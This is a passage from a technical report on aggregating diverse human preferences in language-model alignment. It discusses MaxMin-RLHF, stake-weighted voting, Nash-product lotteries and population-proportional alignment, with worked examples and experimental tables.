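4. It estimates the expected reward that the language model's current answers give each group, and finds the group with the lowest.
5. It adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and returns to step 4.

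Step 2 works better with several comparisons per person. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.4. The first model fits twice as well after one comparison and 32 times as well after five.

Steps 4 and 5 look for the policy π that maximises

min(E[r₁], E[r₂], …) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where E[r₁] is the expected reward of group 1, KL measures how far π has moved from the original model π₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In the three-policy example, no lottery over the policies leaves anyone worse off than group C, so the algorithm would train on C's reward from start to finish. If the original model picked each policy a third of the time and β were 1, the trained model would pick Z 94 per cent of the time. In other cases the lowest group changes during training, and the updates alternate between groups.

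Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use a minimax theorem to show that the policy with the highest minimum group reward also maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The weights are the ones that make the best achievable sum as low as possible. In the three-policy example, group C gets all the weight.

### Results with simulated users

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated preference data favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that pooled training can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would barely affect the majority. The experiment is weaker evidence about real conflicts, since a review can easily be both positive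 and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with opposite preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted answers a primary-school child could understand and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could understand. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly and unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the users. Each group had 40 users, and 30 of them supplied training data. When the two groups were the same size, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

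For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on data with different group ratios. On the first pair, the model trained at a ratio of 1:1 predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. The model trained at 10:1 predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare the new models' answers with the original model's, judging by each group's taste. The table gives the new models' win percentages, with the majority group first in each pair.

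| Training | Child / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

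MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 models without lowering the majority's. But its reward models had learned from equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 models. Compared with those, the win rate of the less satisfied group rose by only 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The test used 50 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 7 points if the prompts are independent. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from balanced data. A developer who knew the groups could get that benefit more simply by giving each group equal weight in ordinary training.

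### Scales, groups and bad faith

Maximin compares levels of reward between groups, but people's choices show only the differences in reward between answers. A developer could therefore add any constant to one group's rewards without changing the reward model's predictions. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, fix this constant by assumption and acknowledge that a different value could change which policy is best.

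Developers can normalise the rewards, for instance by subtracting each group's lowest reward from all its rewards. In the three-policy example, this gives group A rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for X, Y and Z, group B 0, 7 and 2, and group C 1, 0 and 4. Every policy now gives some group 0, so only a lottery can raise the minimum. The best lottery picks X 65 per cent of the time, Y 15 per cent and Z 20 per cent, and puts each group 1.45 above its worst policy. Members of group C get an expected utility of 1.45, whereas maximin on the original rewards would have given them 4. Other researchers subtract a group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation, which would give another answer because each normalisation defines being badly off differently.

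The number of groups matters as much. If a developer assumes two groups in the three-policy example, the algorithm has to put group C with A or with B. If each merged group's reward is its members' average utility, Y has the highest minimum of the three policies in both cases. The method then selects Y, the only policy that gives group C nothing, even though the worst-off merged group appears to do well. If the developer assumes too many groups, the small ones supply few comparisons, so their reward models are unreliable, and a group may have the lowest estimated reward because of an error.

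A group may also look badly off because its members clicked at random. Their reward model would give every answer nearly the same score, so no change to the language model could raise their reward much. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, it largely determines the policy. A few random clickers could have this influence under maximin, whereas under a weighted sum their reward would have almost no effect on the policy.

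Consistent choices don't show that people are acting in good faith either. The algorithm gave a preference for unfriendly answers the same standing as any other, and raised that group's win rate above 55 per cent. Because maximin ignores group size, a few people who coordinate their choices could get the same treatment for a much worse preference. Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties, and which of their preferences are admissible, are settled before training begins. Someone still has to make those decisions, and maximin provides no method for making them.

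### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Suppose answer y gives everyone a utility of 5, while answer z gives half the population 10 and the other half 0. The averages are equal, but any egalitarian rule ranks y higher. In a second population, both answers give everyone 5. People in the first population almost always choose the same answer, half of them y and half z, while everyone in the second chooses at random. If each person compares the two answers once, y wins half the time in both populations, so collecting single comparisons from more people can't distinguish the two cases.

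A second comparison can distinguish indifferent people from divided ones. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and answer the same question twice, the indifferent people give the same answer both times in 50 per cent of cases, and the divided people do so in about 99 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe two theorems of this kind, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues, in a separate paper from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Both theorems assume that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The first also assumes Bradley-Terry noise, and the second assumes that people always choose what they prefer. In both models, one comparison per person can't show which of two answers an egalitarian rule should favour. Under mild further conditions, two per person are enough to recover how tastes are distributed across the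 population, and a developer could then optimise any welfare function.

The assumption about features matters more than it seems to, because people's choices alone don't determine which answer is best under maximin. In the example, repeated choices show that there are two opposed camps, but not which answer is the compromise. The same choices would result if z gave everyone 5 and y gave 10 to one camp and 0 to the other, and z would then be the maximin choice. The linear models avoid this ambiguity because they add no personal constant to the weighted sum, which fixes everyone's level of utility as well as the differences.

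Average utility is hard to recover too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn it exactly from anonymous comparisons, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many comparisons per user are needed to rank models by it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much recorded disagreement reflects lasting differences and how much comes from forcing people without a clear preference to choose. A developer could ask people to choose the best of three answers, or record how long they take to decide. Either method can provide more information than a single choice between two answers, but pooled datasets that don't record who made each choice can't be repaired afterwards.

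### What it costs to learn every group's reward

Zhong and colleagues, who first circulated their work in March 2024, study the easier case in which the developer knows which party made each comparison. In one of their examples, two equal parties judge three answers. The first party values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the second values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits evenly, so B can't be identified as the compromise. With a separate reward for each party, both maximin and the Nash product select B. An even lottery between A and C would also give each party an expected ½, but Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that don't randomise when they work with learned rewards.

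Their method estimates all the parties' rewards together and allows for error by scoring each policy on the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. It then picks the policy with the best score. With high probability, the resulting welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C · √((r² + d·r²·log d/M + log(M/δ))/n).

Here M is the number of parties, n the number of comparisons from each, d the number of features, and r the number of dimensions along which tastes vary. δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and C is larger when the data contain little information about the answers the best policy would give. Quadrupling n halves the bound. Adding parties also shrinks the middle term, because everyone's data contribute to learning the shared dimensions.

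The same formula holds for average utility, the Nash product and the minimum, so once the parties are known, a developer can't reject maximin for inherently needing more data. The bound may still be looser for one rule than another, because C depends on the best policy under the chosen rule. If parties supply different amounts of data, n is the smallest of those amounts, so a minority with few recorded comparisons weakens the guarantee for everyone.

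In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues' method came closer to the best Nash product than two pooled reward models did. One of the pooled models weighted every party equally but still fell well short of the best product, however much data it had. So balancing the data doesn't always help as much as it seemed to with Tulu2-7B.

### Cheaper methods

MaxMin-RLHF needs a new round of reinforcement learning whenever the developer changes the groups or the rule. Two methods from 2025 avoid most of this retraining by reusing models that are each built for a single preference.

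Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, cover the whole family of power means, including maximin (p = −∞). The developer sets a target, such as a reward of at least 0.5 on every aim. The algorithm measures the current rewards, finds the nearest point that meets the target, and uses the direction towards that point to set the weights in an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards. It optimises this sum by combining the existing models, then measures the rewards again. In tests on Llama 2 with seven rounds, the method reached a higher minimum reward than MaxMin-RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14). Its minimum was slightly lower for harmlessness and humour (1.10 against 1.15), although Xiong and Singh describe their results as better overall.

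Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, raises each model's probability for an answer to a power, multiplies the results and rescales them. The powers add up to 1. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 65, 30 and 5 per cent, and another gives them 5, 30 and 65 per cent. With equal powers, the second answer rises to 45 per cent, because each of the others gets only 5 per cent from one of the models. MPO searches for the powers that give the maximin policy, without further reinforcement learning.

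MPO and MaxMin-RLHF were compared on Qwen 2.5-7B with three aims: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Under a strong penalty for drift, MPO's lowest win rate against the original model across the three aims was 53.1 per cent, compared with 46.1 for MaxMin-RLHF. Under a weak penalty the figures were 46.3 and 44.6, so both models lost to the original on their weakest aim. MPO must keep several models in memory, and adding an aim means searching for the powers again.

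MaxMin-RLHF has since become a baseline for newer methods, but its 2024 results come from models far weaker than today's. The 2025 tests also used small models, and most of them balanced qualities of an answer instead of the interests of different people. Xiong and Singh also tried to satisfy two groups with different targets at once, but set those targets by hand. Wang and colleagues assume that the developer already knows which preference each labeller holds, and they name unobserved preferences as the next problem. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to discover the groups, but only among simulated users, each played by GPT-4 following a one-sentence instruction about what to like.

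## Influence in proportion to stakes: Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal

MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the least satisfied group, however small it is and however much others lose. Majority voting counts each vote equally, even when some people have much more to gain or lose than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) account for both numbers and stakes in *Democracy and Proportionality*. They propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. By interests they mean how well a person's life goes, so strong feelings or large sums of money alone don't create a large stake.

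On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a national election. People with no stake get no vote, which is why a town's residents decide local matters without asking the rest of the country. A person should make a decision alone if it affects only her, such as what to believe. Individual rights, which many theorists treat as limits on democracy, therefore follow from the same principle as voting.

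Brighouse and Fleurbaey appeal partly to respect and autonomy. They argue that equal votes are disrespectful when people who hardly care can overrule people with a lot to lose, and that people control their own lives better if they have more say over what affects them most. Their most precise argument is a short theorem about outcomes.

### Why the weighted vote finds the larger total

Suppose each person votes for whichever of two options, x and y, gives them more utility, and their vote has a weight of |uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)|. A supporter of y adds uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) to y's lead. A supporter of x subtracts uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y), which changes the lead by the same expression, uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x). Adding up all the votes gives

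lead of y = Σuᵢ(y) − Σuᵢ(x),

so the option with the larger total utility wins. In the three-policy example, the 30 people with a stake of 7 therefore outweigh the 70 with a stake of 1, and Y beats X. *The price of ‘one person, one vote’* defines that price as the welfare lost when a voting rule has to treat everyone alike. Here it is 140 units.

The theorem also covers rules that give extra weight to the badly off. The designer passes each utility through a function f that rises more slowly at higher levels, and uses |f(uᵢ(y)) − f(uᵢ(x))| as person i's weight in the choice between x and y. With plain utilities, Y beats Z by 210 to 40. If f is the fifth root, each member of group C has a weight of 1.32 and each member of group B has 0.23. Z then wins by 13.2 to 10.6.

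Because the weighted vote follows a total, it can't produce a cycle like the one among the 23 ballots in the first section. It also avoids a problem with voting on issues separately. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe three people voting on three proposals, each of which greatly benefits a different person and slightly harms the other two. Equal votes defeat every proposal by two to one. Votes weighted by stakes pass all three, and if each proposal brings one person a gain of 10 and the others a loss of 1 each, everyone ends up 8 better off.

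Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is useful even if the organiser already knows the stakes, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they prefer. This is much less true in some cases than in others. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a city voting on taller buildings to provide affordable housing. Ten per cent of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, with a utility of 100 if the plan passes, and the other 90 per cent are homeowners with a utility of 1 if it fails. The renters' total gain from passing the plan is more than ten times the homeowners' total gain from rejecting it. But anyone who knows why the renters' stakes are so high can also guess how they will vote, so the choice of weights nearly settles the result.

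### More than two options

With three options, a person's stake depends on which two are being compared. A member of group C has a stake of 1 in the choice between X and Y, 3 between X and Z, and 4 between Y and Z. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a separate weight for every pair, and admit that this can be tedious. Ten options would require 45 weights per person.

Flanigan and colleagues ask how well a voting rule can perform with a single weight per person. In one version, each person votes for their favourite, and their vote counts in proportion to the gap between their best and worst utilities. These gaps are 2, 7 and 4 for groups A, B and C, so Y wins with 210 points against 120 for X and 40 for Z. In another version, the weight is the person's highest utility, and X wins with 360 points against 270 for Y and 40 for Z. Both versions have a distortion of at most m, the number of options, but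 they can pick different winners.

No rule that names a single winner can do much better with only one number for each person's stakes. Suppose people have different favourites but share a second choice. Their ballots and stakes can be the same whether that second choice is worth nearly as much to them as their favourite or worth nothing, so any rule risks a bad mistake. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that most common voting rules have unlimited distortion even with exact stakes, because they can elect an option that is nobody's favourite.

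### Who measures the stakes

The estimates can be rough. Flanigan and colleagues show that if an organiser overstates some people's stakes by up to a factor of δ, the distortion rises by at most that factor. In the vote between X and Y, an operator who estimated each group B member's stake at 3 instead of 7 would still choose Y.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by a theory of justice, and prefer one that favours the worse-off. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that whoever sets the weights settles this disagreement before anyone has voted. This objection is strong, and it applies directly to an AI developer who decides that one group's complaints concern basic interests and another's are matters of taste.

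Angell and Huseby also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives a slightly disadvantaged person a larger stake than a better-off person whom the decision affects far more. This seems to be a misreading, because the weight in the theorem is the difference a decision makes to someone's interests, after any adjustment for how badly off they are. If the decision barely affects a person, their weight is small unless they are very badly off. Angell and Huseby want weights to depend only on how much a decision affects each person, but they add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, which brings back some priority for the disadvantaged.

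### Exaggeration and fixed budgets

When someone else fixes the weights, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly between two options. But if the operator asks people to report their own stakes, they have an incentive to exaggerate. For example, if each member of group A claims a stake of 4 in X against Y instead of the true 1, X wins by 250 to 210.

When people have a limited budget of influence to spread over several decisions, exaggerating their stakes in one leaves them with less influence over the others. Flanigan and colleagues analyse a scheme in which the squares of a voter's weights can add up to at most 1. Under some simplifying assumptions about how people vote, someone with stakes of 3 and 4 in two decisions gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and so does someone with stakes of 30 and 40. The weights therefore show how a person's stakes in different decisions compare, but not how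 large those stakes are relative to other people's.

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca defend equal budgets as the ideal because they give everyone the same total power. Angell and Huseby reply that this can leave one person with less say than another over a decision that affects both equally. Flanigan and colleagues suggest choosing a set of issues on which everyone's total stakes are similar. For example, a city could put public transport and pothole repair on the same ballot, since people without cars care more about transport and drivers care more about potholes. Balancing stakes this way gets harder as the number of groups grows, and an AI operator can't easily choose which issues its users will face.

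### Equal status

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson hold that everyone who has a say in a decision should have an equal say. If one person's vote counts twice as much as another's, the two may no longer relate as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people whose votes have different weights can still relate as equals when their stakes in the decision differ.

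This reply is convincing if the larger weights go to different people on different issues, since someone with little influence on one issue may have more on another. It is weaker if the same people always have the larger weights, or if the weights are public. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and they don't want to rank ordinary adults by moral competence, partly because a low public ranking would humiliate people. An official finding that someone has little at stake might be less insulting, but they would still know that their vote counts for less.

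### Stakes are not holdings

Companies and blockchain organisations also use "stake" for the shares or tokens someone owns, which this report calls a holding. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) uses it in this sense and looks for formulas that reduce the influence of "whales", the largest owners. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense, by contrast, a large stake is a reason for more influence.

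People's holdings can be proportional to their stakes. If a decision will change only a company's share price, each owner's financial gain or loss is proportional to the number of shares they own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention shareholder voting as an example of proportional power. But their definition excludes purely financial stakes, and a thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little else. Allocating votes by holdings also excludes people who own nothing. An investor with a million tokens in an AI service may hardly notice a change that cuts off a disabled user who relies on it every day.

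### Dividing water in proportion to claims

A weighted vote between two policies still gives one side everything. If Y wins, members of group C get nothing, however heavily their votes were weighted. A different kind of proportional rule divides the outcome itself.

Shilov and colleagues' irrigation example shows how this works. Farmer i has water rights cᵢ and receives xᵢ units of water, each worth qᵢ to that farmer. The weighted Nash product is

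(q₁x₁)^c₁ · (q₂x₂)^c₂ · … · (qₙxₙ)^cₙ.

Maximising it is equivalent to maximising its logarithm, which is the sum of all the terms cᵢ log qᵢ + cᵢ log xᵢ. The terms with qᵢ don't depend on the allocation, so they drop out. A little more water for farmer i raises the sum at a rate of cᵢ/xᵢ. If this rate were higher for one farmer than for another, moving water to the first farmer would increase the sum. At the best allocation, the rates are therefore all equal, which makes each farmer's water proportional to their rights:

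xᵢ = total water · cᵢ/(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Suppose two farmers with equal rights share 100 units of water, and each unit is worth 1 to the first farmer and 4 to the second. The Nash product gives each farmer 50 units. An unweighted sum of utilities gives all the water to the second farmer. Maximin gives the first farmer 80 units and the second 20, so each gets a value of 80. Under the Nash product, neither farmer can gain by lying about what a unit is worth, because that value doesn't affect the division. The regulator must still decide what rights each farmer has, and the result is this simple only if every unit is worth the same to a given farmer.

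### What the baseline does

In the irrigation example, Nash's baseline (what people get without an agreement) is no water, and Shilov and colleagues leave out upfront costs, which the farmers may not want to disclose. If those costs are included and the first farmer has to spend the value of 30 units before growing anything, the product becomes proportional to (x₁ − 30) · x₂. It is largest when x₁ − 30 = x₂, so the first farmer gets 65 units and the second gets 35. Including costs therefore lets a farmer gain 15 units by inventing a cost of this size.

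The division would be the same if the first farmer had no costs but could take 30 units without anyone's agreement. A strong bargaining position raises a farmer's share just as hardship does. That is reasonable for a theory of what bargainers will accept, but less so for a theory of fairness. In a traffic example, Shilov and colleagues use commuters' delays without traffic control as the baseline, which ensures that the new policy makes nobody worse off than before.

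Designers can also set a baseline without discussing it. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies how to learn one policy from several users' pairwise preferences, and maximises the product of their expected scores. It subtracts nothing from the scores, so every user's baseline is zero.

### Lotteries that no group can improve on

An operator can't pour policies out like water, but it can divide probability between them. Suppose any group of users may take control of a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. A lottery is in the core if no group could use its share to make at least one member better off and none worse off, even if it got nothing from the rest of the probability. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, state the condition for utilities that are never negative. A group of s people out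 of n can block a lottery p if there is another lottery p′ for which

(s/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member i, with a strict inequality for at least one.

None of the three policies is in the core if it is chosen with certainty. X gives members of group B a utility of 2, but they could put their 30 per cent of the probability on Y and get 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Y gives group C nothing, but C could put its 10 per cent on Z and get 0.4. Z gives everyone 4, but groups A and B could put their combined 90 per cent on Y and get 4.5 and 8.1 respectively.

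A lottery that maximises the Nash product is always in the core. Let p be that lottery and p′ any other. Moving a little probability from p towards p′ changes the sum of everyone's log utilities at a rate of

Σ (Uᵢ(p′) − Uᵢ(p))/Uᵢ(p) = Σ Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p) − n.

This can't be positive, because p already has the highest sum. The ratios Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p) therefore add up to at most n. If a group of s people could block p, each member's ratio would be at least n/s, and at least one would be higher. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible because nobody else's ratio is negative.

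The proof relies on being able to give any option as much probability as needed. It can fail if each option has a maximum share, as in a committee election where nobody can fill two seats. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) develops a different solution for such elections, based on the amounts each voter contributes towards the winning candidates.

Blair and Larson apply the Nash lottery to statements that a language model writes for people who disagree. A separate model represents each person, and the probability it gives a statement serves as that person's utility. In a small test with 81 possible statements, no group could block the Nash lottery, but groups could block both a uniform lottery and the statement with the highest total utility. The guarantee applies to utilities based on these probabilities, which may be a poor measure of how much people like a statement.

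### Two lotteries in the running example

Random dictatorship gives each group's favourite policy a probability proportional to the group's size. This is the water rule again, because maximising the product of everyone's chances gives the same probabilities if each group cares only about the chance of getting its favourite policy. The Nash product of expected utilities also depends on how much people value their second and third choices.

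| | Chance of X / Y / Z | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% / 30% / 10% | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 469 |
| Nash product | 0% / 70% / 30% | 4.7 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 518 |

Members of group A lose 0.8 each under the Nash lottery, while members of B gain 3.2 and members of C gain 0.2. Both lotteries are in the core in this example, though random dictatorship isn't always in the core. If everyone has a different favourite but shares an excellent second choice, the whole population can do better by picking it for certain.

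The Nash lottery never picks X, even though X is the favourite of 60 per cent of users. Group A has no grounds to block the lottery, since putting its 60 per cent on X would give it an expected utility of only 3.6. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) describes the same effect and defines another kind of core, which uses the probability that a person's favourite wins instead of their expected utility. Random dictatorship passes that test here, but the Nash lottery fails it. The right test depends on whether people want a share of the decisions or only good results.

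The Nash lottery is also easy to manipulate. If one member of group A falsely claims to get nothing from Y or Z, the product of expected utilities would be zero unless X had some chance. The probability of X therefore rises from 0 to about 10 per cent, and that person's true expected utility rises from 4.70 to 4.83. If all 60 members do the same, the probability of X rises to 90 per cent, with Y at 10 per cent. Each member of group A then gets a true expected utility of 5.9, but the total across everyone falls to 444.

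Random dictatorship avoids this problem, but hardly any other rule does. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem, which applies when there are at least three options and people may have any utilities. Under these conditions, any strategyproof rule that never picks an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody must be a random dictatorship.

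More is possible when people only like or dislike each option. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study a rule that gives each of n people control of 1/n of the probability. Each person's share goes to the most widely supported option among those they like. The rule is strategyproof and gives like-minded groups influence in proportion to their size. It can lose some welfare, though the loss was small in simulations with few people.

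### When to draw lots or take turns

The same percentages can describe a single draw or a division over time. If the operator draws once and keeps the result, group C has a 70 per cent chance of permanently getting nothing. If it draws afresh for every conversation, members of C get Z about three times in ten. Aziz and colleagues think that mixtures suit frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as dividing a television channel's hours between languages, and that a single choice is best for rare, high-stakes ones.

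Taking turns works well for disagreements about an assistant's style. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. A separate majority vote on each prompt would remove emojis from every answer, whereas a proportional method that takes earlier results into account would allow them in about 40 per cent of answers. Taking turns works less well when a good result on one occasion can't make up for a bad result on another. Excellent advice the following week doesn't compensate a user who got no usable advice in a medical emergency.

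Taking turns can also respond to how urgently people need something. Elokda and colleagues describe a motorway with fast lanes, where drivers bid tokens that they can't sell. The system collects tokens from those who use the lanes and redistributes them to all drivers at the end of the day, so people save their tokens for days when they are in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting equilibrium maximises the Nash product of people's long-run rewards. An AI operator could ration computing time in the same way.

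Some decisions need the same answer every time. If an assistant refuses a dangerous request 70 per cent of the time, a user who asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting help at least once, so the lottery does little to protect people who wanted the assistant to refuse. An assistant also should not give a false answer to a factual question in 30 per cent of conversations because 30 per cent of its users believe it.

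## Language models aligned in proportion to population shares

Random dictatorship requires a list of everyone's favourites, but the developer of a language model usually has only anonymous comparisons between pairs of answers. Ordinary training turns these comparisons into one preferred answer even when people are divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 57 per cent of the question-and-country pairs in one opinion dataset, no answer had more than 60 per cent support. Models asked such questions directly still put too much probability on one answer.

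### Peters's argument for proportional shares

To stop the majority from winning on every prompt, as it did in the emoji example, Peters would give more influence on later prompts to raters who have often lost. One method for doing this comes from Phragmén's rule, a parliamentary voting rule from 1894. In a simple version, each decision adds one unit of load, split equally among the raters who approve of it. The method picks the option that would leave its supporters with the smallest total load per person. Suppose 60 raters dislike emojis and 40 like them. On the first prompt, leaving emojis out would give each supporter a load of 1/60, and including them would give each supporter 1/40, so the majority wins. On the second, another win would bring the majority's load to 2/60 each, which is more than 1/40, so emojis win. After five prompts, emojis have won twice.

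Peters reports preliminary evidence from the Moral Machine, a dataset of people's judgements about how a self-driving car should behave in a crash. Peters and two co-authors trained a model of each participant and used these models to vote on new cases. Proportional methods produced decisions that reflected several moral perspectives, whereas Borda-style voting and a single model trained on everyone's answers mostly followed the majority.

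The approach requires data that link each rater's choices across prompts. Peters also leaves open what proportionality should mean when those choices mix taste with judgements of quality. If 40 per cent of raters like emojis, they can plausibly claim that 40 per cent of answers should include them, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to raters who mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

### Four axioms

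In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to achieve proportional shares without knowing who made each comparison. They group people by their favourite answer and set four axioms for any rule that assigns probabilities to answers.

Monotonicity requires that an answer's probability not fall when some people rank it higher and nothing else changes. Nash learning can violate this. In the example with 23 ballots, it gave R a probability of 1/11. If one voter who ranked the options PRQ moved R to the top, R's probability would drop to 1/13, because a bigger win for R over P raises the probability of Q.

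Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must be at least as likely to give the preferred answer. For example, it can't be more likely to give a garbled copy of an answer than the clear original.

Population-proportional alignment requires a model to choose each group's favourite answer with a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population. For groups of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, α = 1 requires probabilities of at least 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and α = ½ requires at least 30, 15 and 5 per cent. RLHF and Nash learning can't guarantee any positive α. If people split 51 to 49 between two answers and nothing keeps the model close to its original behaviour, a model trained by either method always gives the first answer. If two per cent of people switch to the second answer, the model always gives that one instead.

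The last axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its ranking. If w is the group's share of the population, the probability of its favourite can be at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, so only a group that contains everyone could make its favourite certain.

The Borda count has no such ceiling. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 per cent of people rank three answers DEF, 45 per cent EDF and 25 per cent FDE. D wins with 1.3 points per person against 1.2 for E. If E's supporters falsely rank D last, D drops to 0.85 points and E wins.

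### Estimating the size of each group

Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms, but pairwise comparisons alone don't provide enough information to implement it. Suppose a third of people in one population rank the answers DEF, a third EDF and a third FDE. In another population, two thirds rank them DEF and one third FED. In both populations, D beats E, D beats F and E beats F by two to one, but E is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

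Comparisons do put an upper limit on each group's size. People whose favourite is y choose y in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than y's lowest win rate,

u(y) = min P(y, z), taken over every other answer z.

Kim and colleagues then give each answer a probability of

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers).

In the three-policy example, X wins 70 per cent of comparisons with Y and 60 per cent with Z, so the group that prefers X to both can't exceed 60 per cent of the population. The limits for the Y and Z groups are 30 and 10 per cent. Since the three groups must add up to 100 per cent, these limits are their exact sizes, and the policy reproduces them.

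For the two populations that look alike, the limits are 2/3 for D and 1/3 each for E and F. The method divides each limit by their sum, 4/3, which gives D a probability of 50 per cent and E and F 25 per cent each. Every group then gets at least three quarters of its share, whichever population is real. In general, the guaranteed fraction α is 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which a developer can calculate from the data.

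Pairwise comparisons sometimes reveal little about how many people favour each answer. If people split evenly between every pair of ten answers, the safest policy gives each answer 10 per cent of the time. But half the population could rank one of those answers first while the other half ranks it last, and its supporters would then get only a fifth of their share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

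The method also meets the axiom on misreporting. In the Borda example, honest rankings give D, E and F probabilities of 44, 36 and 20 per cent. When E's supporters lie, these become 30, 45 and 25 per cent, so E rises only to its supporters' true share. In general, a group can't push its favourite above u/(u + 1 − w), which is never more than (1 + w)/2. For a group of 10 per cent this limit is 55 per cent, though the group could get close to it only if nearly everyone preferred its favourite in each comparison. The limit doesn't cover duplicate accounts, which would make the group look larger than it is.

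This assumes that people never choose an answer they like less. With the noisy choices used earlier for the three policies, X beats Y only 51 per cent of the time, so the estimated upper limit for group A is below its true size of 60 per cent. The method gives X about 41 per cent, Y 39 and Z 21. Group A gets about two thirds of its share, which is less than the calculated guarantee of 79 per cent.

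### From shares to the majority's choice

A developer may want to favour answers that win most comparisons. Kim and colleagues add a soft-max setting β, which makes each probability proportional to

u(y) · e^(β · u(y)).

This is the original method when β = 0. In the error-free three-policy example, β = 5 gives X 89 per cent, Y 10 per cent and Z 1 per cent. As β grows, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest limit. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it has the highest limit, because its lowest win rate is above a half and every other answer's is below.

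No rule can always choose the majority's preferred answer with certainty and also guarantee each group part of its share. When people split 60 to 40 between two answers, choosing the majority's answer with certainty gives the 40 per cent none of their share.

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 simulated comparisons in each run. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences about colours and writing styles. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The last column shows how much of its population share the worst-served group received.

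| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of a group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional (β = 0) | 60% | 49% |
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| Colours | Proportional (β = 0) | 62% | 9% |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0% |
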